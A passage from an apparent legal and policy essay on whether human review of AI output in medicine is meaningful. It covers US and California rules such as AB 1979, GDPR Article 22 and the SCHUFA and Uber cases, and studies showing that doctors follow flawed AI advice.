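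A company that sold diagnoses from a chatbot with no doctor involved would plainly break this law, unless the state had waived it for a trial. The law is harder to enforce against the invented clinic. Its patients have presumably had an examination at some point, they have a medical reason for their drugs, and a licensed physician issues every renewal. To discipline her, the board would have to argue that a reasonably careful physician would have opened the chart. Such an argument about the standard of care usually needs expert witnesses and a particular patient, and nobody is likely to make it until something has gone wrong.

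Mammography has a more detailed rule. Under a 1992 federal law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets standards for every facility that takes mammograms. Each report must name the "interpreting physician", who must hold a licence, have specific training and interpret at least 960 examinations every two years to stay qualified. Software can mark suspicious spots and propose a reading, but a facility cannot lawfully send out a report without such a physician. A radiologist who accepted the software's reading in all 960 examinations would still formally keep her qualification.

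The standards also require facilities to check their results. At least once a year, each facility has to compare its positive readings with what biopsies found, for each physician and for the facility as a whole. Since September 2024 it has also had to calculate how many cancers its readers detect, how many women they call back and how often a positive reading turns out to be cancer. If the facility learns that a woman it screened later developed breast cancer, it has to review her earlier images.

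Of these rules, the audit requirement comes closest to testing whether the professional affects the result. A radiologist who has stopped looking will show up in the audit if her software is poor, but if it is good, her figures will be good even though she contributed nothing. To measure what she adds, the facility would have to save the software's reading before she sees it and compare both that reading and hers with the biopsy, which the standards do not require.

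### Supervising by video

Medicare pays for some services only if a physician directly supervises the nurse, technician or assistant who provides them. In a doctor's office, this used to mean that the physician had to be in the office suite and immediately available, but not necessarily in the room. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Medicare began to accept a supervisor who was available by live video (audio alone is not enough). It made this change permanent from January 2026 for most services, but not for operations that come with a standard period of follow-up care.

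When Medicare extended the pandemic rule, it explained that the supervisor need not watch the service as it happens, as long as she is immediately available to join by video. She would therefore breach the rule by being unreachable. An auditor could prove this with an operating schedule showing that she was in surgery at the time, or with evidence that the clinic had no working video link.

Direct supervision exists mostly so that a doctor can help if a patient reacts badly to an infusion or a technician has a question, so it would be unfair to call it a failed attempt at review. A doctor on video can often give that help, which matters to a rural clinic without a physician on site. Such availability becomes a problem if a clinic presents it as a check on what an AI recommends, because an assistant who follows a program's mistaken advice may have no question to ask, and then the supervisor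 never hears of it. Medicare's exception for teaching clinics also has a limit of four residents, but its definition of direct supervision has no similar limit, so one physician could be on call for a large number of rooms.

### Reviewing: denials and messages

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to the kind of decision that Cigna's doctors signed in bulk. It prohibits an insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and must do so by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

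SB 1120 is easier to enforce than a bare requirement of review because it lists what the reviewer has to look at. If an insurer's system shows that the doctor never opened the patient's file, she can hardly have considered the history in it. The practice the former Cigna doctor described would be very hard to defend under this wording. A violation is harder to prove when a reviewer opens each file for five seconds. She has looked at the right material, so a regulator would have to show that nobody could have considered it in that time.

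SB 1120 also focuses human review on decisions that can deprive a patient of treatment. Its ban on decisions by software covers denials, delays and modifications but does not mention approvals, so insurers can argue that a program may approve treatment without human review. Reserving doctors' limited time for the other decisions seems sensible, although wrongly approved treatment can also do harm.

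In AB 3030, another California law that took effect in January 2025, review instead removes a duty. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. In a letter or email, the disclaimer goes at the beginning. Neither the disclaimer nor the instructions are required if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.

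There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A doctor who reads a draft, agrees with it and sends it has adopted it as her own, much as she might adopt a letter her secretary typed. A disclaimer could worry patients needlessly or teach them to ignore disclaimers. But the exemption applies equally to a doctor who glances at the draft and clicks Send. The patient sees no warning and may assume the doctor wrote the message, so a nominal review leaves the patient with less information than no review would have. Proving a breach would require showing that nobody read the message, perhaps from how long it was on screen before it was sent, and clinics have no evident reason to collect that evidence against themselves.

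### Software that a doctor could check

Federal law also contains a rule about review that applies to the design of software, not to doctors. Clinical decision support software can count as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In December 2016 Congress removed some of this software from the definition of a device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recounts. The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an article by the law firm Cooley, calls the exempt software "non-device" and the rest "device" software.

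To be exempt, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, which excludes a program that reads mammograms. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. Finally, as the FDA quotes the condition, it must be intended to enable that professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she is not intended to rely primarily on them.

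Because the condition uses the words "intended" and "enable", a developer can satisfy it with a program that shows which test results and which guideline led to its advice, even if every doctor who buys it accepts the advice without reading it. The FDA could challenge the exemption by showing that the program does not show the reasons for its advice, or that the developer advertises it as something doctors need not check. A clinic's failure to check the advice would be weak evidence of what the developer intended.

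The invented clinic's software might not qualify for the exemption, because "Stable, labs current" does not show the physician which laboratory results the program used or how old they are. If the developer added the potassium value, its date and a note that the program does not read scanned letters, the product would have a much better claim to the exemption. It would also be a better product, since a careful physician would know where to look, though she would still have only ten seconds.

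The January 2026 guidance does take some account of working conditions. According to the National Law Review, the FDA now considers how time-critical the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation. It has also removed most, but not all, of the language that automatically denied the exemption to software for time-critical decisions. "Time-critical" most naturally describes an emergency such as sepsis, where the patient's condition sets the deadline. A repeat prescription for blood pressure can wait until morning, so the physician is short of time only because of the clinic's quota, which the software developer does not control.

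### How California rewrote AB 1979

California's legislature spent much of 2026 choosing between the verbs in the table above. Mia Bonta, a member of the state Assembly, introduced AB 1979 in February as a placeholder that made no substantive change to a privacy law. By March the bill contained a sweeping ban on AI in clinical work, and by September a much milder duty had replaced the ban. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) collects the legislative summaries of the bill's versions, and the table below applies each one to the renewal that the invented physician approved.

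| Version | Duty on the clinic | The lisinopril renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Not to use AI for any activity that requires a licensee's professional judgement | Forbidden, if writing a renewal requires judgement |
| 9 April | Not to use AI to replace professional judgement | Forbidden, if her click left the judging to the software |
| 23 April | To ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on AI output, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when approving one | A breach, since she had only the software's line to go on |
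| June | To ensure that no decision rests solely on AI output, and that the professional retains the ability to exercise judgement | Still a breach, because of the word "solely" |
| 2 July and final | To take reasonable steps so that the professional retains the ability to exercise judgement | Probably lawful, unless ten seconds deprives her of that ability |

The California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored the bill. Its stated aim, in the fact sheet *A.B. 1979* (2026), was to have licensed professionals keep making the decisions about patients. The March text would have gone far beyond that. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) describes it as a ban on AI for any activity requiring a licensee's judgement, with an exception for documentation and communication that involve none. Nearly everything a doctor does with a patient's record takes some judgement, so the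 text, read literally, would have barred doctors from using AI to help them think.

Changing "any activity requiring" to "replace" in the bill did not satisfy its opponents. The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, objected that the bill would still keep AI out of patient assessment and clinical notes, even under a physician's direct supervision. A wider coalition that included hospitals and insurers called the wording vague. Staff of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, similarly pointed out in their *Bill Analysis* (2026) of the April 9 text that the bill did not define professional judgement and that cautious practitioners might give up legitimate uses of AI.

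The wording of 23 April came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), which proposed it as an answer to these concerns. Clinics could use AI freely, but someone had to think before a decision took effect. Bonta's statement in the same document may explain why she wanted this. She cited a 2023 study in which support from a systematically biased AI model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%, and concluded that having a human in the loop is "not a panacea". The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the 23 April text adds that each violation could have carried a civil penalty of up to $2,500.

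This was the only version that required both independent judgement and some basis for the decision other than the AI's output. Farouk (2026) opposed it on behalf of the California Hospital Association in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, a letter to the Assembly. He called the obligation to "ensure" judgement "structurally unenforceable", because a hospital would be responsible for something only the individual clinician can do. He also argued that "clinical decision" was so broad that it covered routine alerts in the patient record and discharge summaries written by ambient scribes, and that hospitals would have to prove their clinicians were not relying solely on such tools.

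The June text of the bill replaced a professional who "exercises" judgement with one who "retains the ability to exercise" it. The July text dropped the ban on decisions based solely on AI and changed "ensure" to "take reasonable steps to ensure". The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) of the July text calls these changes "moderately significant", which somewhat understates them. It still lists Kaiser Permanente, which wanted further amendments, among the bill's opponents. The National Union of Healthcare Workers, which accuses Kaiser of screening patients by algorithm, supported the bill.

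The July text did add one firm prohibition, which survives in the law. A clinic may not use AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. A clinic whose program sent renewals to the pharmacy with no prescriber involved would clearly violate it. In the example, however, a physician must click before anything goes out, so the clinic would argue that its software does nothing independently. The ban therefore requires what Baum and Laux call a gate, but does not specify what the person at the gate must do.

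A companion prohibition, present in some form since March, may matter more to companies such as Akido. It bars clinics from using AI to direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff in a clinical function reserved for licensees. Whether ScopeAI may suggest questions to Akido's assistants will depend on whether taking a history this way requires a licence, or only the diagnosis that follows does.

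The governor signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026. It has no urgency clause and specifies no starting date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association's final position as neutral. In *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, National Nurses United counted AB 1979 and AB 2575, a companion bill dealing partly with liability, among the country's strongest protections against untested AI.

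Both sides had some reason to be content. If a nurse thinks an algorithm is wrong about her patient, the law now requires her employer to take reasonable steps to let her act on her own judgement. This protects professionals who want to disagree, but does much less about those who have stopped checking the algorithm's output, because they are still able to use their own judgement even if they don't.

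The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), contains no rule on batch approval, no minimum review time and no limit on how many cases one person may approve. Much will depend on the meaning of "ability". A working Reject button is enough on a formal reading, but on a practical reading a physician with twenty minutes for 120 renewals cannot exercise independent judgement on most of them, and a clinic that sets such a quota has not taken reasonable steps. The practical reading seems better, since a duty to take "reasonable steps" would have little point if a button satisfied it. But a regulator would have to build that case from staffing rules and queue records, because the legislature removed plainer words that would have made it easy.

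The law places the duty on the facility or practice, but its enforcement clause names only physicians as violators, and they answer to the state medical boards. Licensing boards can also seek a court order where a violation amounts to unlicensed practice. Earlier versions listed sanctions for licensed facilities and clinics, which were later removed. The law leaves other legal remedies open, so a clinic may still face legal action.

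### Why legislators settle for presence

One explanation for such rules is that presence is easy to observe. An inspector usually arrives months after a decision and finds records that show who signed, when, and whether she had a licence, but not whether she thought about the patient. If a statute requires thought, the inspector must either accept the signature as proof of it, in which case the requirement adds nothing, or question doctors about individual cases, which is slow and invites rehearsed answers. Legislators who expect this may prefer a modest rule that they can enforce. Farouk's objection to AB 1979 applies a similar argument to hospitals, which can verify that a doctor signed but cannot do her thinking for her.

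He is right about the doctor's thinking, but a hospital affects it by setting the length of the queue, choosing what appears on the screen and determining how much trouble a rejection causes. These facts are about as easy to observe as a signature. Medicare counts residents per supervisor, SB 1120 lists the records a reviewer must consider, and the mammography standards require results for each physician. California could have limited approvals per hour or required clinics to plant some wrong outputs and count how many their reviewers caught. European data-protection law has a test of whether human involvement is meaningful.

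So the difficulty of observing judgement can explain why legislators avoid the word, but not why they so often require only presence. The final wording of AB 1979 is not especially easy to check either. An inspector could more easily find out whether a physician had anything besides the AI's output in front of her than whether she "retained the ability" to judge it. The bill's history suggests that opposition to stricter requirements was also a reason. Organisations of doctors, hospitals, insurers and technology companies opposed the stronger versions, and the hospitals became neutral once the legislature had weakened the bill.

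Presence rules still do some good. A physician who must approve every order can stop one that looks wrong, although her ability to catch errors depends on what she can see. The rules also give a medical board, which has no power to suspend a program, a doctor it can suspend for signing for the program's work. That threat may lead her to refuse an impossible quota, but it works less well if the clinic can easily find another doctor who will accept it.

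## Meaningful involvement: how the law tries to exclude a mere signature

Under European data-protection law, a court can find that a decision was fully automated even though a person approved it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, called this right a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

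An organisation may still let a computer decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. The conditions are stricter for health data, where the organisation needs safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If the invented clinic were in Paris and its software sent out renewals by itself, the clinic would probably have to ask every patient for consent.

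It would avoid all this if a physician's click were enough to stop the decision from being "solely" automated.

### A token gesture

Europe's national regulators rejected that reading before the GDPR took effect, through their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party. Its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) warn that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies a computer's profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

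Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, human oversight counts only if it is meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. For example, if a computer produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding, Article 22 does not apply. When organisations assess the risks of their data processing, they should also record how far a human is involved and at what stage.

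The physician who renewed the lisinopril would struggle to meet this standard. She had authority and competence, but she considered only one line of text. The guidelines list decisions that affect access to health services among those that can be significant enough to fall under Article 22, though her clinic might argue that a renewal is too minor. Refusing a renewal clearly affects access, and granting one that endangers the patient's heart should be at least as significant.

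These criteria resemble the five tests, except that the guidelines do not mention time. To object to a ten-second review, a regulator would have to argue that nobody can consider all the relevant data that quickly, which should be easy. But the guidelines are advisory, and courts can interpret Article 22 differently.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells these scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made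 the decisions.

The data-protection commissioner of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

The judges held that calculating a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. They divided the article into three conditions. First, there has to be a decision, a word they read broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Second, the decision has to rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that the score was calculated that way. Third, it has to affect the person significantly. Here the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies for a bank loan, a score that is too low leads to a refusal in almost all cases.

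They also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could describe its score as mere preparation and escape the rules. OQ could then not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU treated the decision as made at an earlier step, where no human was involved, so the quality of the bank employee's later review of OQ's application did not matter and the court did not examine it. A company that sells clinics a program for ranking patients by urgency could face the same argument if clinics almost always follow the ranking. The argument is weaker against a clinic that runs its own software, because the judges were worried about a gap between two organisations, which a single clinic does not have.

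The finding about "almost all cases" shows only how often the lender agrees with the score, not whether its staff thought about each application. The difference hardly matters to an applicant who wants to know how SCHUFA calculated her score, but it would matter a good deal to a doctor accused of not having thought about her patient.

### Two employees at Uber

The outcome of the Uber litigation depended on what the human reviewers had done. Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud among drivers. When it flagged someone, two members of Uber's risk team decided whether to close the driver's account, and Uber's internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. Four drivers who lost their accounts this way sued in Amsterdam.

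The law firm De Clercq reports that the district court accepted Uber's description of a specialised team whose two members had to agree, and concluded in Uber's favour that there had been meaningful human intervention. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that ruling for three of the four drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the appeal judges found that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced these decisions, and saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in a phrase quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

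The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him in person before closing his account, which the court thought made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. An interview can bring out information that the software did not have and that two employees looking at the same fraud alert may never learn, though it doesn't prove that the interviewer had an open mind.

The case also shows that a company may not have to explain its algorithms if a court accepts its human review. The drivers had asked how Uber's algorithms worked, and the judges held that the GDPR's right to such an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the ruling, criticises this restriction because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. Metikoš prefers the wider reading of the Austrian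 regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. On the Amsterdam court's reading, a patient whose doctor reviewed the AI's proposal has a weaker claim to know how the AI reached it. Similarly, a reviewed message in California can go out without an AI disclaimer.

Uber's human reviews are again in dispute. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined the company €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers, as the French regulator, CNIL, announced in *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch regulator's deputy chair said that Uber had closed accounts without warning or human involvement. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber replied that its policies include human reviews, and it will appeal.

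### Britain, California and the AI Act

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether involvement meets that standard must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The government can also specify by regulation which cases count. The Act permits many solely automated decisions that the EU would prohibit, if people can contest them and obtain human intervention. But it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use health data, so a British clinic still has reason to care whether its reviewer's involvement is meaningful.

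California's privacy regulator chose a more exact definition. Its rules on automated decision-making, with which businesses must comply from January 2027, apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human is involved only if she

- knows how to interpret and use the technology's output,
- reviews and analyses that output and any other relevant information, and
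- has the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis.

The rules cover decisions to provide or deny health care, but California's privacy statute exempts most patient records because state and federal medical privacy laws already govern them, so a clinic will seldom have to meet this definition. It is still the clearest definition of the group, and a legislature could copy it into a medical statute. In AB 1979, it would have been a much firmer test than the "ability" to exercise judgement.

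Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the system must enable an overseer to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias (which the Act names explicitly), interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

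Most of this describes what an overseer must be able to do. Article 14 requires an actual check only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A hospital could buy software that fully complies with Article 14 and still give its doctors ten seconds per patient. A patient's lawyer could argue that "support" includes enough time, but the Act does not state this explicitly.

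The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments to the Act had entered into force and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including these duties. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, such as the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment.

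Four criteria recur in these texts, though none of the texts develops all four equally.

| | Knowledge | Authority | Actual consideration | Influence on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Competence to change the decision | Authority to change it | All the relevant data | Required: routine application without influence does not count |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Weight of profiling in the decision is one factor |
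| California's privacy rules | How to interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | The output and other relevant information | Not separately required |
| EU AI Act | Competence, training and a system the overseer can understand | To override or stop the system | Required only for biometric identification | Not required |

### Ninety-eight approvals out of a hundred

Suppose a doctor in a European hospital approves 98 of 100 treatment proposals from an AI system, and one of the 98 patients complains that a computer decided her treatment. The patient can cite SCHUFA and argue that the hospital draws strongly on the software. The hospital can reply that the two rejections prove the doctor is free to refuse. Neither argument is very persuasive without more facts.

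In one version of the case, the doctor spent five hours on the proposals, or three minutes on each. According to the log, she opened every record. She rejected one proposal because of an allergy mentioned only in an old letter. In another version, she finished in four minutes, approved 98 proposals in one batch and rejected the two that the software had marked as uncertain. The agreement rate is the same in both versions, but a court applying the European guidelines should call the first review meaningful and the second a token gesture.

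The case is harder if she opened 40 of the records and approved the other proposals from their summaries. The answer may then depend on which patient is complaining, because Article 22 protects each person against a decision about them. The Amsterdam court divided the Uber drivers in this way. A court would therefore want to know what the doctor looked at in this patient's case and for how long, and whether she can give a reason for her approval that was not in the software's summary.

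The court would also need evidence about her training, both in the relevant field of medicine and in how this software goes wrong, and about her authority to reject its proposals. Her two rejections are good evidence of that authority only if no manager overruled them. They are much weaker evidence if the hospital reprimands doctors who reject too many proposals. An audit of the 100 proposals would also help, since her agreement rate means little until the court knows how many of them were wrong.

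The hospital holds much of this evidence, but the GDPR helps the patient by requiring an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it processes personal data lawfully. Uber lost partly because it could not explain what its employees had contributed. A hospital that expects such a complaint therefore has a reason to keep logs of what its doctors open.

### Careful review that misses the error

A doctor can satisfy all these criteria and still let most of the wrong proposals through. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's work were plainly involved in a legally meaningful way, yet they made its diagnoses worse more often than better. The requirement of influence does not solve this problem, since a reviewer who replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one has also influenced the result. A patient who wanted someone to catch the mistake may reasonably object that the law guarantees only a review.

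The best reply is that a court can find out what procedure was followed. It usually has to judge one decision, made months or years ago, and it can establish whether the doctor opened the record, what the record contained and whether she was allowed to refuse. A catch rate describes many decisions, and nobody can calculate it without knowing which proposals were wrong, and doctors may disagree about that. Clear procedural criteria also let a hospital know in advance what it has to do.

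Besides accuracy, Article 22 protects people's chance to be heard by someone who can change the outcome. A doctor who listens and then makes an honest mistake has still given her patient that chance. A driver accused of fraud may mainly need to be heard, while a patient with dangerously high potassium mostly needs someone to notice it.

The practical argument is also weaker for regulators than for courts, because regulators can inspect thousands of decisions at once and order tests. But courts sometimes use aggregate evidence too, as the CJEU did when it relied on what happens to loan applications in almost all cases. If a hospital had measured how many planted errors its doctors catch, a judge could use that figure, but none of these laws currently expressly requires hospitals to measure it.

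## Reliance, workload and skill: how a working review weakens

A doctor's review of AI output can work well at first and become nominal within a year, even if the rules, the software and the doctor stay the same. Suppose the physician at the invented clinic had begun more carefully, spending four minutes on each renewal and opening every chart. For weeks, nearly every chart confirmed what the software had written, so she began to skip the ones that looked simple. She finished the queue earlier, and the manager added patients to it. She then paid less attention to each patient, and after a few years of approving renewals she was out of practice at deciding them herself.

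A working review can weaken without anyone being lazy or dishonest, because each step is a fairly reasonable response to the one before. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Several experiments show that doctors follow wrong advice from software. The claim that caseloads grow rests more on economic reasoning than on measurement, and studies of whether doctors lose their skills have produced conflicting results.

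### Why checking stops paying

Suppose the software is right in 499 cases out of 500. A doctor who checks all 500 will confirm 499 times what she had already read on the screen. Every check takes time, but only one patient benefits, and that patient will probably never know. If she skips a check, she almost always loses nothing. When she lets an error through, she may not hear of it, because the patient recovers anyway, or falls ill weeks later and goes to another hospital. She therefore comes to believe from experience that skipping checks is safe, whether or not it is.

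A doctor who has nothing else to go on has good reason to defer to software that errs less often than she does. That deference becomes automation bias when she ignores evidence against the output. As long as the software is right, both habits lead to the same result, so she gets no warning that she has slipped from one into the other.

People also defer to a program more often as its output becomes harder to corroborate, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the spot. To check the words "labs current", the clinic's physician has to open the chart, find the results and read their dates. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) suggests that this difference in effort explains why AI has helped doctors more with images than with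 open-ended diagnosis, where checking an answer takes much the same reasoning as finding one. He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

A doctor also cannot easily tell from her own patients how often the software is wrong. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez points out that clinicians see such alerts one patient at a time. In a renewal queue, where errors are rarer and mostly silent, a physician would be even less likely to notice if the software got worse.

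### The arithmetic of a faster queue

The figures here are hypothetical. A doctor who works 480 minutes a day without breaks can handle 24 cases at 20 minutes each, 120 at four minutes or 480 at one minute. The table assumes that the AI makes one error in every 500 cases, whatever the doctor's pace.

| Minutes per case | Cases per day | Working days between errors | Hours of review per error |
|---|---|---|---|
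| 20 | 24 | about 21 | about 167 |
| 4 | 120 | about 4 | about 33 |
| 1 | 480 | about 1 | about 8 |

At 120 cases a day, the reviewer meets an error every four working days on average. If the errors fall at random, about three five-day weeks in ten will contain none. If she catches half of the errors, she catches one roughly every eight working days, or about once in a thousand cases. If the supplier then improves the software until it makes one error in 5,000 cases, she will meet an error about every two months.

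At a faster pace, more errors reach her each day and she has less time to find them. At one minute per case, about one of the 480 cases she reviews each day contains an error, and she has no indication of which one.

Clinics usually buy such software to see more patients or employ fewer doctors, so a physician who spends four minutes confirming a correct renewal looks underused. If a manager cuts the time per case from four minutes to three, complaints will probably not rise, because few errors reach patients in any month and few of those patients will trace the harm to a renewal. The manager can then cut the time again. Eventually the doctor may have too little time to read charts, without anyone having decided that she should stop reading them or noticed that she no longer can.

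Larger caseloads have a benefit too, because some of the added patients would otherwise have waited weeks for their prescriptions. A clinic could also keep the time per case fixed and use the savings elsewhere. But savings are easier to count than missed errors, so a manager who relies on the available figures will tend to choose speed.

Attention then suffers for two reasons. Sánchez cites research showing that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Repetition also weakens attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and keep asking for permission. Users who receive many such requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan as a faithful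 account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. A physician who relies on the one-line summary instead of the chart takes much the same shortcut.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

Researchers test reliance by planting wrong advice and measuring how often doctors follow it. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience protected them only partly.

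Software can also mislead by omission. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which she does not act because the software did not prompt her. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without it but only 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included far more AI errors than a clinic would see. Still, the result is worrying for a renewal queue, because the software also raised no alarm about the lisinopril error.

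Experiments with language models have found similar effects, at least in written cases. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians were given unaltered recommendations, and the other half were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

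Three doctors graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant belonged to. The average score was 84.9% in the group given unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group given some flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Half of the advice in the second group was sound, and only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The averages therefore probably understate how much a flawed recommendation hurt the performance of a physician who opened it.

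Neither haste nor ignorance about AI is a good explanation for these physicians' mistakes, because they had more than 12 minutes for each case and had taken a course on AI. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it cannot show that the course was useless. Doctors in a real clinic would see errors in far fewer than half of their cases, which might make them less watchful than the participants, but treating real patients might make them more watchful.

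The same group followed up in 2026 with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that physicians who also saw a warning cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The cue included a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. The improvement suggests that many of the physicians could recognise a flawed recommendation when prompted to look again. But the traffic light also gave them new information about which advice to distrust, so closer attention may not explain the whole gain.

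### When the doctor would have made the same mistake

When a doctor agrees with a wrong AI, she may have followed it, or she might have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a trial in which 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A computer randomly assigned each consultation to take place with or without an AI assistant that listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the unassisted consultations, the assistant still ran, but the doctor could not see it.

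When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden, after adjustment. Doctors evidently make some of the same errors as the software even without seeing its suggestions. The gap of 17 percentage points may be the result of reliance, but it was not statistically significant.

The assistant also improved the doctors' diagnoses. Their list of up to three contained the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. The researchers had chosen difficult cases and did not let the doctors look anything up, so the benefit in ordinary practice may be smaller. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant. One of the three authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes it.

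People defer to human advice too. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Part of what psychologists call automation bias may therefore be a general habit of taking advice when unsure. The practical difference is that a doctor may ask a colleague about a few patients a week, while the software gives her an opinion on every one.

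Doctors sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Goh and colleagues gave physicians difficult written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently did not just copy its answers, but the trial did not establish why. They may have asked the model poor questions or held on to their own first impressions.

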